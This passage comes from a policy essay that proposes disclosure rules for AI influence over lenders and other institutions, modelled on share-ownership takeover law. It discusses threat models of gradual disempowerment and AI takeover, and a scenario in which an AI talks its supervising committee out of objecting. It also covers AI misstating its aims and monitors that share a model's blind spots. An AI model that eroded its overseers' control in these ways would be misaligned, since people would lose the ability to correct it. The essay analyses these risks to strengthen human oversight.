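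The list of decisions reserved for humans might include starting a large training run, deploying a model, or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as AI takes on more work, but has not said which ones. A company that writes its own list can keep it short, so Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the government draw up a standard one. Reports of breaches would then show whether the limits hold, although a company can report only the breaches it notices.

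### Who would receive the reports

Pistillo and colleagues want the American government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write the reporting standard. Companies could then report confidentially to the authorities, publish the information in the safety reports that California and New York laws require, or both. Independent evaluators or government assessors would check this information. Apollo already tests AI companies' monitors, so it could gain work from such a requirement.

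Officials would learn from confidential reports how far delegation has gone, but investors and the public would not, whereas anyone can read a Schedule 13D. Companies have commercial reasons to want confidentiality. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data and interviews with staff but redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and other developers could use them to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

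Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this review that voluntary access will probably not be enough. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through. They propose giving government assessors access that doesn't require the company's consent, though turning the measures into legal triggers is a separate task.

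### Governments

Governments have mostly counted AI systems instead of the decisions those systems affect. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. British government departments must publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, which can include tools that only give advice.

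A register lets people find out that a system exists and ask questions about it. But each tool gets one entry, whether it handles ten cases a year or a million. If an agency replaces five small systems with one that does far more, its register gets shorter even though the agency relies more on AI.

Registers also miss systems that managers don't know about. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write that, as they understand it, most organisations now have unapproved AI agents in use. They propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or organisation. This would help establish who is responsible for an agent's actions, but the number of registered agents would be a poor measure of AI influence, just as the number of employees is a poor guide to who runs a company.

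Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to measuring influence. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the rules by having someone sign each decision. Before using a system, the department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, based partly on how seriously its decisions could affect people and how easily those decisions could be reversed. Departments publish the results. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

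This approach would treat a system that recommends refusing people benefits as more serious than one that sorts post, even if the second makes far more decisions. It doesn't measure how often officials follow the recommendations. An official who accepted every one would still satisfy the requirement for a human decision. A seeded-flaw test could reveal whether that official was checking them.

### Listed companies and financial firms

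Companies' annual reports cover much more of the economy, but most reveal little about delegation. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, and the share that described the company's use of AI rose from 13.8 to 45.2 percent.

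In 2025 only 4.3 percent of reports contained what Jaworski and Sutton class as substantive disclosure of AI risk, which describes a specific problem and concrete steps to deal with it. Their example is a company's statement that it has spent £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with European law. An investor who read that statement still wouldn't know what the three systems decide or whether anyone ever overrules them.

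The figures on AI use are also less reliable than those on risk. When Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a set that a person had checked, the model was right about 82 percent of the passages it labelled as describing a risk, but only 57 percent of those it labelled as describing the company's own use of AI. More importantly, the study counts what companies choose to write. A company can mention AI often because investors like to hear about it, or say nothing while an AI system sets most of its prices.

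*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined 75 large American money managers that had disclosed their use of AI in Form ADV, a filing that investment advisers make to the SEC. Only 24 of them reported a formal policy for governing it. The paper also cites a LinkedIn poll in which 88 percent of finance professionals said they had no working framework for governing AI agents, but people chose whether to answer, so the poll may not represent the industry. Neither figure measures how much a firm has delegated to AI, because a firm that uses AI to summarise news counts the same as one that lets it trade.

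Aldridge and Krawciw propose four layers of control:

- a review of the goal that the firm sets for an AI system, as strict as for any other risk policy;
- alarms that compare the system's current behaviour with its behaviour when the firm approved it, and a way to shut it down;
- checks on parts that come from outside suppliers, such as a language model that the supplier may change;
- a comparison with other firms, to find out whether many of them are making the same trades.

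The alarms would detect changes that don't affect the share of decisions made by AI. Suppose an AI system makes 60 percent of a fund's trades in both January and December, but has retrained itself every month in between. The fund's reported delegation hasn't changed, although the system now trades by rules that nobody at the fund has approved. The alarms would not measure the share itself, so a firm would need both measures.

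Comparing firms addresses a risk that no firm can find in its own records. In August 2007, forced selling by one or more large funds caused losses at many others that held similar portfolios but had no formal connection. AI could produce the same pattern if many firms trained similar systems on the same public data. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of two trading agents, the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. The data were synthetic, so these numbers only illustrate the danger.

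To look for it, a regulator would need to know which models and suppliers each firm relies on. Jaworski and Sutton found that British companies that name their AI suppliers mostly name the same few, most often Microsoft.

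## What a reporting rule for AI influence would contain

Ownership-disclosure law specifies who must report, what triggers the report and when it is due. None of the main AI laws sets such requirements for an institution's growing reliance on AI, and nobody seems to have published a proposal to adapt the ownership rules to cover it. The case for an AI reporting rule of this kind rests on analogy, without evidence that it would work.

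### What AI laws react to

Most of these laws apply to companies that build AI models and usually use computing power to decide which ones. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" by default if its training took 10²⁵ operations, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). California's SB 53 starts at ten times that figure, and its duties concern catastrophic risks and "critical safety incidents", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues describe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

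The federal FRONTIER bill also starts at 10²⁶ operations but adds duties for larger developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a developer as large if, together with its affiliates, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill went to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 with the Californian law as closely related statutes.

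Another bill in Congress would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). A separate bill would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

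| Law or proposal | What triggers a duty | Does it react to growing influence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Computing power; regulators can also consider other measures, including 10,000 registered business users | Partly, through the number of users |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Type of use, such as credit scoring; serious incidents | No |
| EU code of practice | A model provider's decision to sign it | No |
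| California SB 53 | Computing power, with more duties for developers with large revenues; incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier development and incidents, broadly as in California | No |
| FRONTIER bill | Computing power, revenue and AI spending; incidents; catastrophic risks, including from internal use | No |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | A model's capabilities; incidents | No, though it covers evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself |
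| AI Risk Evaluation bill | Computing power | No |

The European threshold of 10,000 business users comes closest to measuring influence, but it counts how many businesses use a model, not how much they let it decide. A model that makes every lending decision at 200 banks would fall below the threshold, even though one that writes menus for 10,000 restaurants would reach it. The rules on high-risk uses, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, would cover a bank's credit scoring of individuals whether AI made 1 percent of its decisions or 90 percent.

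Incident rules miss reliance that grows for years without an accident, and they can also miss a series of small failures. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no way to count related incidents together when each falls below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

Officials could raise the FRONTIER bill's thresholds but not lower them. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to heavy AI spending spares start-ups needless red tape. But Congress had to lower the Williams Act's threshold within two years of passing it, and a similar correction to the FRONTIER thresholds would need a new law.

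The bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, so a state could probably require lenders to report how much they rely on AI.

### Using the SEC's forms

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes expanding two forms that listed American companies already file. It would add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, generally within four business days. It would also add a section to Form 10-K, the annual report on a company's business and risks, covering how the company uses AI, who oversees that use, and which outside models, data sources and cloud providers it depends on. The design comes from the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity.

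A company would report an AI incident if it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) prefer this test to thresholds based on a model's capabilities, because it is based on how AI affects a company's operations, customers and earnings.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 to show that investors lack this information. An AI model labelled 67 percent of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text as positive and 18 percent as negative. Companies evidently use 8-Ks mostly for good news, but the figures don't show how much bad news they left out. Annual reports may not fill the gap either. Jaworski and Sutton found almost no disclosures of actual AI harm in British annual reports, and suggest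 looking in court filings, enforcement records and incident databases instead.

A materiality test could catch some growth in AI influence. Strauss and colleagues say a company should consider filing an 8-K when, for example, it moves a core function to an outside model. But a lender that delegates a little more each month, and earns a little more as a result, may never make a single change that looks like a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that if disclosure follows financial risk, harms to society that cost the company little may never appear in its filings.

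The proposal also depends on companies being listed, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote. A 2012 law made it easier to stay private by raising the threshold for SEC registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to look through such vehicles and count the investors behind them. A rule on AI influence would need to look through software products in the same way.

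### Who reports, and when

A buyer of shares reports its own stake, but an AI system can't file a report, so the duty must fall on its supplier or its user. The user is the better choice because a user such as a lender knows which decisions it makes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers may not know how people use their models, especially models that anyone can download.

Suppose a rule requires large lenders to report when AI settles more than 10 percent of their consequential decisions, and to update the report each time that share rises another five percentage points. A decision counts if the system makes it alone or if staff routinely adopt its advice. The regulator lists the consequential decisions, such as granting a loan, setting its interest rate or cutting a credit limit, so that lenders can't choose what to count. The 10 percent figure would be a compromise, like the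 Williams Act's 5 percent threshold.

The period over which lenders measure AI's share of decisions affects when they report. If the share rises from zero by one point a month, and the number of decisions stays constant, a 12-month average passes 10 percent only when the current share reaches 16 percent, while a three-month average passes it at 12 percent. A quarterly figure therefore reveals a gradual change sooner. A lender about to install a system that will take it past the threshold should report beforehand, as a buyer must disclose its plans for a company on Schedule 13D.

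Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the law, then to ask how early anyone can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But they conclude that it works best as a first filter, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. AI influence fits the purpose of this rule much better but is harder to measure and check. The rule could filter first by type of decision, so that only institutions making decisions about credit, jobs or medical care, for example, would have to calculate AI's share of influence.

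A lender would also have an incentive to conclude that it was below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many do nothing. Requiring every large lender to file its figure each quarter, even if it is zero, would partly address this. The regulator could then easily spot missing reports or a suspicious cluster of lenders at 9.9 percent. It could also check some of the figures against the lenders' own records. Strauss and colleagues note that European law requires users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs.

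The lender might have 30 days after the end of each quarter to file. A Schedule 13D is due within five business days, but the reason for that deadline mostly doesn't apply here. The SEC's *Statement on Beneficial Ownership Proposal* justified a shorter deadline by saying that activists were withholding market-moving information from other shareholders. A slow rise in AI influence rarely harms anyone so immediately. Speed matters more when a lender dismantles its means of taking decisions back from the AI, for instance by dismissing the staff who review them, so it should report that within five business days.

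Reports filed that quickly will contain mistakes. The AI Incident Reporting bill deals with this by letting developers file an initial report and add details later.

### What the report would say

A lender's equivalent of the Schedule 13D would cover:

- the model, its supplier and any outside data service it depends on;
- the share of each type of decision that it settles, with and without human approval;
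- how often staff overrule it, and how many planted errors they catch;
- what the supplier can change without the lender's consent;
- any plans to extend its use or to cut the staff who could replace it.

Lenders would probably object that competitors could learn from these reports and fraudsters could exploit them. The list leaves out how the model weighs an application, which is the most sensitive part. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure to competitors can also be beneficial by spreading useful ideas. People who know how a system judges them may also improve their behaviour, for instance by adopting better financial habits.

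Some details would still need to stay confidential, such as the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of decisions for programmes that use frontier AI, in which officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. A lender's report could similarly disclose the model, its supplier and the shares to everyone, but the detailed test results only to the regulator.

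American lenders might also argue that the rule compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", according to Bommasani and colleagues. Requiring lenders to report a percentage fits that description better than requiring them to write about whether they use AI responsibly.

### Four products, one model

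A lender might make 100,000 consequential decisions a year and buy AI products from four vendors. One product screens applications, another sets interest rates, the third adjusts credit limits and the fourth decides which late payers to pursue. Each makes 4,000 of the decisions, or 4 percent, so none passes the 10 percent reporting threshold and the lender reports nothing.

All four products run on the same model, so that model makes 16,000 decisions, or 16 percent. If it underrates people with irregular incomes, one product may refuse them a loan and another may charge them too much. A rule that counted each product's decisions separately would not require a report of the model's combined share, even if the lender used 25 such products and the model made every decision.

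Just as ownership law adds together the stakes of holders who coordinate, the AI rule would add together all products built on the same model, including different versions of it. It wouldn't require evidence of an agreement, since copies of a model can make the same mistake without one. The lender should count each affected decision once instead of adding percentages, since two products may act on the same case. If two of the four products each had to approve the same 4,000 applications, the model would affect 12,000 decisions.

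Vendors could object that their products may behave differently because each vendor gives the model different instructions and trains it further on different data. The rule could count the products together unless the lender showed that they do behave differently, just as the UK Takeover Code presumes that certain parties are acting in concert unless shown otherwise. The lender could test this by running all four products on the same invented customers. If two products each misjudge 5 percent of customers and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same customer in only 0.25 percent of cases (0.05²). If both misjudge the same customer in 3 percent of cases, the lender should count them together.

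The lender may not know which model a vendor's product contains. British public companies can ask shareholders who else has an interest in their shares, and the lender would need a similar right to question its vendors.

Aldridge and Krawciw come closest to proposing this kind of look-through. They would have financial firms name any shared fraud-scoring vendor or data consortium that their AI agents depend on, and estimate how much of the agents' decision-making relies on it. This would also reveal a weakness that the rule for models would not, since four products with four different models could still make the same error if they all relied on one faulty source of data.

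### What follows from crossing the line

When an investor crosses 5 percent of a company's shares, the main consequence is public disclosure, and the same could apply when AI influence crosses 10 percent. A report need not imply that a lender, for example, has done anything wrong, since its AI system may make better decisions than its staff did.

A higher threshold could trigger a duty modelled on the mandatory bid. Borrowers can't sell out as shareholders can, but at a threshold of, for example, 30 percent, they could gain the right to have a person decide their case afresh. Reviewers would have to record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, because the right would do little to help borrowers if reviewers simply copied it.

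An independent tester could also run seeded-flaw tests on the lender's staff. The FRONTIER bill would require outside assessments of very large AI developers, and OpenAI supports that requirement without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support is weak evidence of how lenders would react to similar tests.

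The closest equivalent to suspending a late filer's votes would be to suspend the AI system's authority until the lender filed its report, but that could hurt borrowers if too few people remained to do the work. A safer option would be a freeze, under which the lender could keep using the system for its existing tasks but couldn't assign the system new ones or dismiss any more reviewers. Under the FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model altogether, even inside the company that built it, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days.

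### Who controls a company run by AI?

Naming a controller is harder if a whole company runs on AI. Anti-money-laundering law asks for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* explains that this definition excludes a computer program even if it has effective control. Open Ownership, which helps governments build ownership registers, knew of no company that an AI system owned and controlled without human involvement. But Wyoming already grants legal entity status to some organisations that algorithms may manage.

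The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, distinguishes four cases:

- A person uses AI to create a false identity and registers a company under it.
- A person uses AI to register companies automatically but still controls them.
- A person sets up a company and lets an AI system control it.
- An AI system sets up and controls a company by itself, perhaps because somebody asked it to make money.

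Existing rules can, in principle, handle the first two cases because a human is still in control. In the third, the law could name the founder as owner even if the founder has no influence over what the company does. In the fourth, the person who made the request may not even own the company.

The Tax Justice Network proposes counting anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers rights to dividends. The proposal would leave at least one person the law could hold liable, and it makes sense because people who set up such companies will usually want the profits.

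The person who benefits from a company may be unable to control it. Suppose an AI system runs a business and sends the profits to a founder who can't change the system's instructions. If a report names the founder, creditors learn whom to pursue but not who can stop the business from harming them. If the system reinvests everything the business earns, there may be no beneficiary to name yet.

A reporting rule could require companies to state separately who receives the money, who can change or shut down the system, and which model the system uses. Open Ownership recommends that registers identify verified humans as beneficial owners, and the same check could apply to the person with power to shut the system down. If a company couldn't name such a person, the registrar would have good reason to refuse to register it.

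## Where the comparison between shareholders and AI systems fails

A reporting rule for AI influence would follow the form of share-ownership law, but AI systems differ from shareholders in several ways. Most of these differences affect only what a report should contain. The most serious one is that AI may come to advise the regulators and courts that enforce the rule.

### Influence has no fixed total

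When the buyer's stake in Example Co rises from 1 to 30 percent, everyone else's combined stake falls from 99 to 70 percent. Control over decisions doesn't have to pass from one party to another in this way. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can make people lose control without AI gaining any. For example, a lender might dismiss its loan officers and then find that its new system gives erratic answers, so nobody can set a lending policy and carry it out.

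People and AI can also gain power together. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money and useful technology as sources of power, and an economy can produce more of both. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will become powerful, and asks separately whether humans would lose power as a result.

Shares are an imperfect measure of control in company law too, though the problem is milder there. Votes add up to 100 percent, but a company can have no controller. The law counts votes because they are a fairly good sign of control. AI's share of a lender's decisions could also be such a sign once the regulator decides what to count, but the disclosure should also state what the staff can still do without AI. If a system makes 40 percent of the decisions, it matters a great deal whether the staff could go back to making them.

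### A buyer has a purpose

The buyer must state its plans for the company on Schedule 13D, and the SEC can punish it for lying. An AI system might have no plans, or might describe its aims wrongly. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, avoids this difficulty by inferring an AI system's preferences from what it reliably does, without claiming anything about its inner states. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to gain it, because each institution has its own reasons to adopt AI.

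Several takeover rules already apply without proof of intent, including the mandatory bid and the British test for shadow directors. A regulator can also make the supplier and the lender report their purposes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a legal identity as "A-corps", which would give injured people another party to sue.

These rules don't replace the advance warning that Schedule 13D provides. A shareholder who reads that a buyer plans to close a factory can act before it closes. A lender can report how it intends to use an AI system, but probably not what the system will recommend a year from now.

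### Nobody gets a price

People who sell their Example Co shares to the buyer receive money and know they have sold something. A lender's managers, by contrast, hand over decisions to AI systems because the results are good, and they keep their jobs and formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition can make this handover hard to refuse, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

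*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay by forecasters who write scenarios about AI, describes a fictional committee that supervises a far more capable AI system. Whenever members objected, the system patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, and they have now stopped objecting. Unlike shareholders in a creeping takeover, the members have lost nothing they would go to court to recover.

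Shareholders who unknowingly sell to a buyer who is gradually taking control of a company don't feel dispossessed, and disclosure rules exist so that they can find out what is happening. A report on AI influence could do the same for managers who each see only their own department.

The managers may also be right to be satisfied. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to treating every handover as a loss. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an AI system that reliably served their interests could be a grave mistake.

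### Taking control back

A shareholder can sell a 30 percent stake in a day. An AI system's position is weaker in one respect, because it owns nothing and its user can switch it off without paying compensation, though someone then has to do its work.

Suppose a lender has 100 trained loan officers and stops hiring, and 15 percent of those remaining leave each year. After five years it has 44. If it then trains 25 new officers a year and people keep leaving at the same rate, it needs another four years to get back to 100, and many of them will be inexperienced.

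The lender may not notice the loss while it is happening. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes human competence as a stock that runs down silently. Reviewers can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to produce equivalent work themselves, and they have no occasion to find out while the system performs well. The commenter proposes keeping people in practice when their skills seem least necessary. The lender could have officers decide some applications without AI, though anyone cutting costs would see this as waste.

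*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. A lender that needs four years to rebuild its staff falls far short of that definition because it can still recover, though slowly.

### Who referees the referees?

Courts, regulators and rival bidders are outside the company being taken over, so they don't get weaker as the buyer gains control. When the railroad CSX accused two hedge funds of secretly acting as a group, for example, the judge worked for neither side. But AI could change how courts, regulators and bidders work at the same time as it changes the companies they watch.

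Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen in government. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Officials reviewing an automated decision might need another AI system to understand it. Elections and oversight boards would continue but have less effect on what the state does.

Control of an agency could shift to AI without the agency losing any staff. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If officials with assistants clear cases faster than officials without them, the agency will probably want everyone to have one. Outsiders will still see the same officials signing the same kinds of ruling.

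If the regulator and the lender use the same AI model, the regulator's system may miss the lender's mistakes because it is prone to the same ones. Suppose the regulator checks 1,000 of the lender's decisions, 50 of which are wrong. A system that catches 80 percent of errors would miss 10. If using the same model reduces that rate to 20 percent, the system would miss 40, and the regulator would report only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions.

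AI could also weaken the regulator's reasons to act. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done much to keep governments responsive. They compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil and depends less on its people. *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass a tax on AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The oil comparison is only suggestive, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a responsive democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. If so, governments have another reason to write the rules early.

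One might expect slow-moving institutions to restrain fast-moving ones. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

- Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes.
- Protecting one institution can put more weight on another. If the state supports people whose wages AI has ended, they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.
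- The same pressures to save money and keep up with rivals affect companies, governments and culture at once.

If AI systems gained influence over the institutions meant to limit them, it would be like a buyer in a takeover gaining influence over the SEC, the courts and every rival bidder while still collecting shares. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical examples. They don't measure how much regulators already rely on AI, but they propose tracking its role in legal processes and policymaking. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

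Corporate referees have never been fully independent either. Directors set the triggers of their own poison pills, and Delaware narrowed its test of control after Tesla reincorporated in Texas. These referees still give investors some protection, so an imperfect referee for AI could also be worth having. A regulator could check lenders with a model from a different supplier, have officials decide a sample of cases without AI, and test its own staff with planted errors.

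The officials also need to understand what they are checking. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that oversight means little unless the overseer knows enough about a system to detect its failures. By that standard, a regulator whose officials can't find errors without AI has delegated its oversight too.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who feel threatened by a technology tend to organise against it. The history of takeovers fits this criticism, since Congress passed the Williams Act in response to surprise cash offers and soon tightened it. But Congress could see and count those bids, and people are less likely to organise against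 a change that nobody has reported to them.

Davidson's main objection is that some humans would stay in charge. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they are few enough to coordinate. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group. In what he calls rough notes, he guesses that all humans losing power to AI that does what it should is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

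If Davidson is right, reporting AI influence as a percentage could hide who controls the AI, which matters more to anyone worried about concentrated power. For example, a lender might report that AI settles 60 percent of its decisions without naming the one executive who chooses the system's instructions.

*How to Count AIs* similarly reassures readers that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep their votes, but doubt that the votes would still decide much. Company law gives their doubt some support, because directors who habitually follow a shadow director keep all their formal powers. Davidson's leaders differ from these directors because they have both a strong motive to notice a shift of control and, if their advisers are as truthful as he assumes, the means to find out.

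Davidson also thinks people will understand gradual problems better once they appear, and can deal with them then. This works only if somebody is measuring the change and people still have the skills to reverse it.

### Gaining from trade while losing power

Another reply is that losing relative power may not be harmful. Matthew Barnett made this argument in January 2025, in a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) shared *Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, yet few people now regret the change. On this view, people could trade with AI systems and grow richer while their share of the economy shrank.

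Mohseni's model gives the conditions under which this works. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes those resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need only 1/*s* of them to live as well as they did before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. If the AI cares nothing for people, a division that leaves both sides better off exists only when

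*θ* < 1 − 1/*s*.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive, so that people need only a quarter of them, and assume that a quarter is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going. An AI that could produce 60 percent of its output alone would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources to keep human help, so both sides could gain from a deal. If it could produce 80 percent alone, it would give up at most 20 percent, which is less than people need. If it needed no help, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output to get an acceptable deal.

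Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people as it grows more capable; the model doesn't predict this. Mohseni notes that AI may continue to depend on people if new tasks for humans keep appearing. The result applies only to AI with its own goals. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it.

Small shareholders can also do well under a controller, for example when an activist improves the company, and they can go to court if the controller later changes the terms. Mohseni points out that a party that is gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so gains from trade are safest while an independent third party can enforce the bargain.

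### Control or just a tool?

Critics could also reject the comparison on the grounds that using AI doesn't shift control at all. Manheim and Homewood mention the automatic controls on a car's fuel-injection pump, which work too fast for anyone to supervise but stay within limits that engineers set in advance. The controls make 100 percent of the decisions about fuel, yet nobody thinks the driver has lost control of the car.

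*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and rules. A critic of *Types of Handoff to AIs* makes the same point about companies. Employees could destroy a company if they all decided to, and the board spends little time watching them, but it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed the company over to them.

If a lender can withdraw its AI system at will, a public report that AI controls 40 percent of its lending would mislead. Customers might leave for no good reason, and after many such reports they might ignore one about a lender that can't withdraw its system. Ownership law reduces this problem by letting passive investors file a shorter form, and an AI rule could do the same for institutions that prove they can withdraw their systems.

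The objection is sound when the lender really can withdraw. Manheim and Homewood cite a 1981 work that defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A manager with an off switch can terminate action, but may not know when to. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decisions may provide only the appearance of oversight.

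*Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that AI has taken over decisions if its views predict them better than the views of the people in charge do. Similarly, if a child king trusts his vizier to run the kingdom, the king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

A regulator can test whether final decisions follow the managers' own choices or the AI system's only in cases where the two differ. Suppose a lender's managers record their choices on 200 applications before they see the system's, and the choices match in 180 cases. If the final decision follows the system in 19 of the remaining 20, the system's choices are the better predictor. The managers may still have had good reasons to change their minds, so the regulator needs other evidence too.

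| Event | If AI is a tool | If control has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Managers change the lender's goals | Decisions soon change to match | Decisions stay much the same |
| The system makes a planted error | Staff usually reject it | Staff usually adopt it |
| The supplier changes the model | The lender tests it first and can refuse it | Decisions change before anyone at the lender notices |
| The lender works without AI for a week | Work is slower but about as good | Work stops or gets much worse |

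The last test is the most direct, but a lender could pass it and still be unable to give up AI. Suppose a loan decision costs $20 with the system and $60 without it. The lender can afford the extra $40 per decision for a week, but if its rivals keep using AI, it may not survive a year. Its managers have the power to stop using the system, but only at that extra cost. A regulator who repeated the test every year could see whether the cost was rising.
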